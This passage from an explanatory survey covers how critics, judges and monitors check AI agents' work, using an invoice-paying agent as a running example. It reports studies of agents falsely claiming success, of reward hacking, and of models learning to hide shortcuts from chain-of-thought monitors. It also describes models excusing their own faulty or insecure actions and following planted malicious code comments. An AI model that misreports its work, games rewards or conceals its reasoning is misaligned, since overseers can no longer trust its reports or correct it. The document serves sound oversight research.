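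Combining these checks with language-model judges reduced the share of accepted translations that were wrong. On the researchers' own collection, the share was 4.8%, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. However, the combination also wrongly flagged 45% of correct translations, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. The numerical check works only when there is something to calculate, and a full vacuity check requires a finished proof.

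Invoice rules are easy to test this way. Someone can try unapproved payments of $999 and $1,001 and compare the verdicts with what the policy's author expects, which would expose the reversed comparison.

### After the verdict

The system still has to report the result, and it often uses a language model to do so. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, point out that a solver's certificate covers the verdict but not the sentence that reports it. They gave five open models verdicts known to be correct and asked for a plain-language answer. Under neutral conditions, the models misreported the verdict in only 4 of 240 cases, all from the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Misreports became common when the researchers placed misleading text alongside the verdict.

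The simplest solution is to have ordinary code write the conclusion. If the solver finds that the March invoice is unpaid, the program prints "unpaid", and the language model can add an explanation underneath. This works only when the solver's result fully determines the answer.

### Checking answers against each other

When there are no reliable records to compare a claim with, a critic can still ask the agent several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. This can reveal conflicts that repeating one question would miss, since repetition only shows whether the agent changes its answer to that question.

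Probabilities are a simple case. If the agent gives a 50% chance that a payment will arrive by Friday, it should give a 50% chance that it won't. If it says 60% instead, someone could sell the agent a bet on each outcome, for 50 cents and 60 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happens. This guaranteed profit of 10 cents is called arbitrage.

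Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a measure. In their version prices move as the bettor trades, so the profit is smaller. For a probability p that something happens and q that it doesn't, it is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, V is about 0.01, the threshold for a failed check. With p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the sum is also 0.1 away from 1, but V is about 0.057. V is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability means a large change in the odds.

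OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles. But passing the check is a poor guide to accuracy. Forecasters with fewer negation errors tended to be more accurate on the market questions but less accurate on the news questions. Another check tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both. Its results tracked accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions.

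Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation check perfectly, even though its answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, measured how many errors consistency checks miss. They took logic problems with known answers and rewrote each in an equivalent form, such as changing "all birds can fly" to "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The right answer stays the same, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. Six models contradicted themselves on 21% to 29% of the 3,091 pairs. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols caused contradictions about twice as often as reordering or repeating the premises.

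The models also gave the same wrong answer to both versions in 14% to 22% of pairs under the default prompt, and in 10% to 29% across all the prompts tested. These are the results for two of the models under the default prompt:

| Model | Both answers right | Answers conflict | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |

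GPT-5.2's answers were wrong in 22% of the pairs where they were consistent with each other (16.4 out of 73.2). A consistency check would have missed all of these errors.

When its answers conflicted, the check proved that there was an error but not where. The answer to the original problem was right in about 62% of the conflicts, so a critic that always kept that answer would be wrong in the other 38%.

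The same uncertainty applies to fault D. If the payment is marked "paid" in the report and "failed" in the log, they can't both be right, but the log may be wrong. The payment tool might have timed out after the bank had already sent the money. An agent that trusts its critic and pays again would pay twice, so it should check with the bank first. Fault E may produce no conflict at all, because the agent's reasoning, payment and report can all refer to the same wrong invoice.

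## What does a language-model critic catch, and what misleads it?

Most of the critics described so far miss Fault E, paying the wrong invoice. Suppose the manager writes, "Please pay the paper supplier's March invoice", and two invoices are unpaid. The supplier bills after delivering, so the invoice dated March covers paper delivered in February, and the one dated April covers the March delivery. The manager means the one dated April. The agent picks the one dated March, the manager approves it without looking closely, and the payment goes through. The account number is right, the steps come in the usual order, and the agent's report matches the bank's records.

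A language-model critic can read the request alongside both invoices and the manager's earlier emails. It might reply, "The manager has been asking about the March delivery, but this invoice is for February's." Unlike the other kinds of critic, it can catch a mix-up that nobody foresaw and give an explanation the manager can check in seconds.

The weakness comes from the same ability. If the agent has written "I found the March invoice", the critic may treat that sentence as evidence that the agent found it.

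### Choices in the design

Developers first choose what the critic sees. More text gives the critic more evidence but could also mislead it, which is why Anthropic hides the agent's prose from Claude Code's classifier.

They also choose when the critic runs. A critic that reads the finished run needs only one call, but it can't stop the payment. A critic that runs after every step can. It usually needs the earlier steps each time, so over a run of n steps it reads

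1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

steps in total. For a run of 50 steps, that is 1,275 instead of 50. Developers can cut this cost by reusing earlier computation, or by checking only before risky actions.

The rubric is the part of the prompt that defines a fault. A vague rubric, such as "Did the agent do a good job?", leaves almost everything to the critic. A specific one, such as "Does the invoice the agent paid match the one the manager asked for? Quote the words that settle it", directs the critic to the right documents. The verdict can be a yes or no, a score, a type of fault or a written explanation, and many critics return several of these.

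Developers can prompt an existing model or fine-tune one, which means training it further on labelled runs. A prompt takes an afternoon to write, while fine-tuning usually requires thousands of examples.

### Checking each step against a list

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a prompted critic that checks a model's chain of thought as the model writes it. Their system splits the text at blank lines and sends each new step to a second model, along with the problem and all earlier steps.

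The rubric lists nine types of error in three groups:

- **Reading the problem:** misinterpreting it, leaving out a condition, or translating it into the wrong symbols.
- **Working it out:** a logical fallacy, a calculation error, or a contradiction.
- **Managing the work:** going round in a loop, drifting from the goal, or concluding without support.

The critic outputs whether the step contains an error, the type of error and a confidence level, along with a quote of the faulty words and an explanation of the problem. An alarm stops the first model from writing more. To limit false alarms, the prompt restricts the critic to judging the newest step and says not to count a guess such as "Maybe X is true" as a mistake.

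Wang and colleagues tested the critic on 450 chains of thought in which people had marked the first faulty step. They also tried the prompt without the list of errors. The table gives the share of chains in which the critic found the right step:

| Model used as critic | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 66.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.6% | 66.9% |
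| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 63.1% |

For comparison, a small model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning found 68.0%.

Most of Gemini 3 Flash's improvement came from the third group of errors. Its score rose from 2% to 94% on loops, from 30% to 98% on drifting from the goal, and from 44% to 92% on unsupported conclusions. The critic's task in the prompt is to judge "logical correctness", and repeating a sentence 40 times is not a logical error. The model could evidently recognise a loop, but the prompt had to specify that loops count as errors. So a language-model critic can work without a complete list of faults, but a good list may help it a great deal.

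The list made little difference on missing conditions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40% without it and 42% with it, and no model scored above 52% either way. To notice a missing condition, a critic has to go back to the original problem, while a calculation error is visible in the step that contains it. Missing conditions matter for fault E because an agent can pay the wrong invoice by losing track of a single word in the request.

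Gemini 3 Flash raised false alarms on two of 193 correct chains, or about 1%. That is an excellent result, but the chains were solutions to mathematics problems, in which each step is usually right or wrong. It is harder to judge whether an agent was right to search a database twice.

Cutting the text into steps at blank lines also caused a problem in one case, when a model fell into a loop without producing any. The critic received the whole loop as one very long step. It detected the loop but ran out of space while quoting it. The response took 50 seconds with the critic and 42 without it.

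### Prompting or training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, compared prompted critics with a trained one on agent runs. They needed many faulty runs with mistakes at known steps, so they took successful runs, changed one step in each and had a language model write a continuation that followed from the change. Some changes caused the task to fail. Others added useless steps or made the agent continue when the task was impossible or already finished.

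This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with the original. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the marked location in 94.5% of them. Liu and colleagues used 90% of the data to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and tested it on the rest:

| Critic | F1 | Located and described the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, prompted | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 0.64 | 9.1% |
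| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.68 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.70 | 5.5% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B, trained) | 0.82 | 53.8% |

F1 here is the average of the scores for faulty and sound runs. Training clearly improved detection. In one example, an agent cleaned an object again after it was already clean. The prompted model missed the repetition because the task still ended correctly, but TrajAD flagged it.

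The last column is harder to interpret. A critic had to name the right step and describe the fault in words that overlapped with a reference description. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the fault. But the overlap test compares characters instead of meanings. TrajAD was trained on thousands of these descriptions, so some of its lead may come from matching their style.

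TrajAD also did well on household-robot tasks when Liu and colleagues left them all out of its training, scoring an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.71 for the prompted model. It located and described the fault in 38% of those runs, down from 53% when training included such tasks. But the faults in the training and test runs were generated by the same method, so the test doesn't show how well TrajAD would detect the mistakes that agents make on their own.

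Liu and colleagues conclude that making the model larger doesn't solve the problem, based on a comparison of models with four and eight billion parameters, both tiny by current standards. The study supports training a small critic if a company needs a cheap one, but it doesn't show that such a critic beats a well-prompted frontier model.

### When the agent reports success

The most troubling results for language-model critics concern false success, as in fault D, where the agent reports that a failed payment succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agents came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so it can identify a failure whatever the agent says.

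Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted them by searching the agent's last message for certain phrases. Phrases such as "has been processed" and "you're all set" indicated a false success, while "I'm unable to" and "transferring you to a human" indicated an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs.

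The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning tended to justify why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share also varied by setting. It was 45% for airline tasks, 47% for retail and 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that an independent check could prevent false successes, although telecom had only 15 of them and differed from the other settings in other ways.

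Advani then asked five language models to judge about 300 of the runs. Each judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence c between 0 and 1. Advani's failure score was c for a "no" and 1 − c for a "yes", so a "yes" with 90% confidence gave a score of 0.1.

There were five versions of the prompt. The judge could read the full run, the run without the agent's last message, or only the user's requests and the tool activity. It could also work through a checklist or go through the run turn by turn. These are the AUROC scores for separating false successes from real ones:

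| Judge | Full run | Last message removed | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of these judges did about as well as guessing, which would score 0.5. With about 200 runs in each comparison, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

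Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's specification of the task, including the actions it expected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 0.63, compared with 0.58 when it saw the last message but not the specification, so the specification may have helped a little, though not nearly enough. Advani instead compares the 0.63 with the model's 0.64 without the last message, and concludes that the judges didn't lack information. The comparison with 0.58 is fairer because the judges with the specification also saw the last message.

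All five judges date from 2024 or 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may do better. The study is a good reason to test a judge on false successes before relying on it, but it can't establish a limit for all language models.

### Why a confident ending works

Advani next compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge that checked the facts would rate them about equally and score near 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30 across every model and prompt, which means they rated runs as more successful when the agent had claimed success.

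The effect was large for three of the judges, whose average failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent used confident language than when it admitted failure. In the invoice example, an agent that said "The payment failed, so I've asked accounts to help" would be more likely to trigger an alarm than one that said "I've paid the March invoice", even if neither had paid it.

A second test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs with such a record, and the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8% of them. This confirms that false success is common even when agents don't write a closing message.

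The judges' AppWorld scores are much less informative. Three judges read the sequence of calls in 200 runs and assessed whether the agent had completed its task. Half the runs were false successes and half were honest failures, so the right answer was always "no". Advani presents the best AUROC, 0.54, as another failure, but a perfect judge would have given all 200 runs the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

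Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 suggest that something about the false successes looked convincing. Advani attributes this to judges treating a long series of actions as a sign of completed work. This may be true, but the data only partly fit. On the hardest tasks, false successes averaged more calls than honest failures, 51 against 34. On the easiest tasks they averaged fewer, 23 against 37, so a judge that favors long sequences should have found them less convincing.

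### A word counter against the judges

Advani also trained some very simple statistical critics. One counts the words and pairs of words in a run, giving more weight to those that are rare in the collection. It then learns which of them tend to occur in false successes. Advani combined these counts with two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The AUROC depended on how closely the tau2-bench test resembled the training data:

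| What was new in the test | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Only the runs | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| The agent's model | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| The tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The business (airline or retail) | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better on new tasks. The word counters did much better than the judges on those tasks, but only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a new business. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, logistic regression's score recovered to 0.83.

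The classifier might simply have relearned the phrase search used to label its data. Advani used phrases such as "has been" to identify false successes, and the classifier's strongest clues include "has been" and "successfully".

When Advani removed the 30 strongest clues, the boosted trees' AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the last message alone. So the classifier must be using other information too. But these scores match those from the easiest test, in which the same tasks appear in training and testing, so the classifier could partly have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

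The labelling also biases the comparison, because every false success contains a confident phrase but a real success may not. This favours a classifier that counts such phrases as evidence of failure over a judge that counts them as evidence of success. A fairer test would compare false successes only with real successes that end with the same kind of claim.

Advani's third check used AppWorld, where the labels came from the database record and the classifier saw only the names of the calls. The classifier's AUROC on new tasks was 0.95, which rules out relearned phrases. But it was separating false claims of success from failures the agent reported honestly, which an operator could do perfectly by reading whether the agent had recorded "success" or "fail". The test included no true successes, so it didn't measure the difficult job of separating false claims of success from true ones.

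The tau2-bench results are therefore the better guide to practical use. Suppose a company can review 10% of its runs. Advani reports that the boosted trees would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. These figures come from two different mixes of runs, as the reported recall and precision imply:

| | Recall | Precision | Implied prevalence | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
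| Boosted trees | 72% | 50% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 58% | 45% | 8% |

If 45% of runs are faulty, a critic that flags only 10% of runs can find at most 10/45, or 22%, of the faults, so comparing 72% with 13% exaggerates the difference. The boosted trees are still better, because they caught far more faults with slightly fewer false alarms, and neither recall nor the false-alarm rate depends on how common faults are.

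It would probably be smaller on new tasks. Advani also gives results for reviewing 5% and 20% of runs, and the three settings together imply an AUROC of about 0.91. This fits the test on familiar tasks much better than the test on new ones, where the AUROC was 0.83.

Half the alarms from the boosted trees were wrong. In 10,000 runs with 700 false successes, they would raise 1,000 alarms, find about 500 of the false successes and miss the other 200. Advani therefore recommends using them to choose which runs a person should read, and not to act alone. They suit this task because they take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. Averaging the two critics' scores, with most of the weight on the trees, raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

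For fault D, a company would do better to look up the payment in the bank's records than to rely on either critic, because those records don't depend on how confidently the agent writes.

### Order, length and chance

A judge that compares two answers side by side may also favour the one in a particular position, such as the first. Developers can detect this bias by swapping the answers and asking again. A critic that judges one run at a time avoids it, although the length of the run may still influence its judgement.

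A language model can also give different verdicts on the same run, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Advani set this randomness to its minimum and saved each judge's reply for reuse. This makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't measure how much the verdicts vary.

Taking a majority vote is a common remedy. Suppose a critic flags a certain faulty run 70% of the time. If three calls are independent, the chance that at least two of them flag it is

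0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%.

But for a fault that the critic flags only 30% of the time, the same vote lowers the chance of catching it to about 22%. Voting makes the critic more consistent, including in its mistakes, so it wouldn't correct a critic that is usually misled by a confident ending.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A critic can read this reasoning too, and may find a fault that isn't visible in the actions. If the invoice agent writes, "There are two possible invoices, so I'll just take the first", the critic has a clear reason to stop the payment.

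OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* tested this on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the work properly, for example by tampering with the tests for its code. The critic, GPT-4o, was weaker than o3-mini, the reasoning model it monitored, but it could be far more effective when it read o3-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. GPT-4o was also among the poor judges in Advani's study, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether the text it reads reveals the fault or conceals it.

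Developers can also use such a critic in training, penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. OpenAI's researchers found that a little of this could produce more capable and better-behaved agents, but with enough pressure the models learned to hide their intentions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should therefore never train on the evidence they use to detect misbehaviour.

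Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small existing run, not part of any production model, in which the training put direct pressure on the reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

During training, words related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the drop in cheating-related words would have thought the model was improving.

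If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46 (1.26 × 36.4), roughly a fourfold increase.

Google also examined a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop, though two runs are not much evidence.

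A critic that relied on the model to admit its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start of the first run and 64% at the end. Admissions would still be useful, but their absence would become weaker evidence that the model had taken no shortcut. To preserve this source of evidence, the invoice agent's developers can reward the agent for paying the right invoice and leave its reasoning out of the score.

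## Can an agent fairly judge its own work?

The language-model critic that needs the least extra computation is often the agent's own model, because it has already processed the request and can reuse that work to answer a follow-up question such as "Was that payment correct?" Suppose the invoice agent has just paid the wrong invoice. Its model might flag the mistake in someone else's work but approve it in its own. It might be able to find the mistake but not check for it. Or it might misread "the March invoice" every time, as other models would too. Starting a new conversation could make the model less lenient, and a prompt to look again could help it find a mistake it hadn't checked for, but neither corrects a misreading that the model always makes.

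### Leniency towards its own actions

Khullar and colleagues measured leniency in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of them from 2025. In one test, a model wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software projects and rated how likely each was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. These are the AUROC scores for GPT-5 rating its own patches:

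| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's own earlier message | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

GPT-5 told good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in the new conversation, so it had the knowledge to judge them. The other two arrangements raised its ratings mainly for patches that failed.

Khullar and colleagues also planted fake maintainer comments in the code, with requests for insecure changes. They kept the patches in which the model had followed these requests, then asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch that appeared as its own work.

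In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction, towards harsher ratings, were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias. These tasks were all short, so the size of the bias in long agent runs is unknown.

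### Why a label has little effect

Telling the model that it had written the patch mostly didn't produce the same leniency. When the patch stayed in a user's message, attributing it to the model or to another model typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

A likely reason is that the labelled patch still appears in a message from someone who wants a review. With a follow-up question, the patch is part of the model's own earlier output, so a harsh verdict would contradict what the model has just done. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to act as coherent agents may encourage them to stand by earlier actions, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

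Naming the model matters more when the question is about its future behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were on average 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent when they hadn't seen the test items, and 0.09 lower when they had. Their answers about a generic agent predicted their own real behaviour at least as accurately. A company that wants to know whether its agent might skip approval could therefore ask it what "an agent" would do.

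### Why tests with fixed examples miss the problem

Developers often test a critic on a fixed set of good and bad actions, most of which come from people or other models. Khullar and colleagues tried this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 patches written by GPT-5 and presenting them as Claude's own. Claude's AUROC was 0.99 in both setups that had lowered GPT-5's scores on its own patches.

This comparison changes both the rater and the author, but when the researchers tested many pairs of models, the bias was again strongest when a model rated its own work. A developer who relied on fixed examples could therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 and get 0.89 in use, and could set the alarm threshold using scores that differ from those in use. A realistic test has to let the agent produce the actions it will judge.

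Fixed examples don't always remove the bias. Models also underrated risks in a set of computer-use scenarios that none of them had produced. But on fixed essays, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay was presented as their own.

There is also evidence that models can judge corrections to their own work fairly. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-tier models write texts under instructions that code could check, such as "use no commas". When a draft broke an instruction, the researchers found an edit that the code confirmed as a fix. They offered the edit to the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, and to a different model in a new conversation.

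Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the other models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they read. The study could also have missed an effect of up to about 13 percentage points.

The difference in task may explain much of the contrast with Khullar and colleagues. A proposed edit shows the model where the fault is, whereas a model grading its own work has to find the fault first. If the result holds for stronger models, an agent could grade its own work poorly but judge a specific correction from another critic reasonably well.

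### Errors a model can recognise but doesn't correct

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models that miss their own errors lack the knowledge to correct them or fail to use it. In the simplest test, a user asks for 1 + 1. Either the user suggests the answer "3", or Tsui inserts it at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The error is the same in both cases, so a model that corrects only the user's version must have had the knowledge to correct the one in its own reply.

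Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On the easiest questions, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 79.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 13.6% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. That relative drop, called the blind spot, is 83% (1 − 13.6/79.7). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models and three sets of questions. None of these models wrote out long reasoning before answering.

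Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot:

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The percentages are the models' average accuracy. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several popular collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. The typical example in two large collections of long, model-written reasoning contains 30 to 170 such words.

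Tsui tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, which shrank its blind spot by 76%. A little of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three question sets, rather than better at correcting its own. But its accuracy after its own errors rose sharply on all three, for example from 2% to 36% on school mathematics.

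Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to agents built on reasoning models. However, the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found persisted in reasoning models, so training that helps a model correct an error mid-answer may not make it a stricter judge of finished work.

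Tests with planted errors also exaggerate how much it helps to move an error into a user's message. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each one to the same model in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case rearranging the conversation would not have been enough.

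In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models explicitly reject an error, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in an agent's recorded thoughts. They asked the model to check its work, either with the error only in those thoughts or with an exact copy in a message from a user, a tool or the system's memory. In ten of twelve settings, the most effective message source raised the rate of explicit correction by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points. For Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics, the rate rose from 0% to 87% when the copy came from memory, but only to 3% when it came from a tool.

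The copy also shows the model which claim to examine. In real use, nobody knows in advance where the error is, so the practical benefit is probably smaller. Labels from outside also carry a risk. The models rarely adopted the false claim by default, but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed that resistance.

A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on school mathematics. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The invoice agent could write down a wrong account number but pay the right one. A critic that reads the reasoning might then flag a correct payment, and a later step that relies on that reasoning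 might use the wrong number.

### Does a new conversation help?

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the obvious remedy. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in four ways:

| What the reviewer had | Errors caught | Findings that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session: the text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 0.286 |
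| Original session: first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 0.271 |
| New session: the text and the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 0.238 |
| Original session: second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 0.217 |

The new session clearly beat only the second review in the original session. Its small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. Song first reported that the new session beat all three alternatives, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records. Language may partly explain even the remaining result, because the model reviewed in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the original ones.

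This weak result doesn't contradict the strong one from Khullar and colleagues. The errors in Song's study were planted, so the test resembles the fixed examples that tend to hide leniency. Song's reviewer also had to search a whole text for faults, while Khullar's model had to rate one patch. A new conversation can remove a reason to excuse a fault, but the model still has to find it, and every reviewer in Song's study missed more than 70% of the errors.

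For the invoice agent, a separate review is still worth the small extra effort. The developers can paste the run into a user's message in a new conversation instead of asking a follow-up question. Song's best reviewer saw only the finished text, but this reviewer needs the manager's request and both invoices as well as the payment, because it can't detect fault E, paying the wrong invoice, from the payment alone.

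### Mistakes that different models share

If an agent's own model misreads a request, a different model might read it correctly. How often this happens depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Even unrelated models should agree more often than that, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But agreement was higher among models from the same company, and among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

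A critic that shares an agent's mistakes is lenient toward its work, whether or not the critic produced that work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap more carefully. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

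κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² × ⅓, or about 81%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

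Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models also had more similar errors. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the similarity caused the higher scores.

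Using a critic from another company may not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and compared the judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means the two judges err on exactly the same pairs.

| Pair of judges | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
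| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 |

The frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated with each other as the Gemini models were. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the correlation among these three was even higher, at 0.56. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a similar pattern in which nine judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

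Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are each right 95% of the time, but 3% of the reference labels are wrong. On most of the mislabeled pairs, all three judges will give the right answer and be marked wrong. Each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate, and the apparent error correlation will be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely affected their results for small open models, but those models made so many real mistakes that a few bad labels could make little difference. Label errors could have a much larger effect on results for judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

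The low correlation between frontier and small open models is also less useful than it looks. The small models were right on only about two-thirds of the pairs, which means many of their independent judgments were wrong. Whether a mixed group makes better decisions depends on the method for combining votes.

### What rules and solvers can inherit

Ordinary code checks work the same way regardless of who or what produced it. This is true of the checker that Guey and Bougault used on drafts and of solvers that test claims. There is also no reason to expect a statistical critic to favour its own agent's actions, although it can learn to treat that agent's bad habits as normal.

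A critic with a different design can still make the same mistakes as the language models it checks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that work like classifiers, returning a probability for each permitted verdict and no written explanation. When Jev was most confident but wrong, ordinary language-model judges gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these "errors" may be disagreements about standards, since the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions that no model knew, but even then the classifier-like models shared the language models' judgements.

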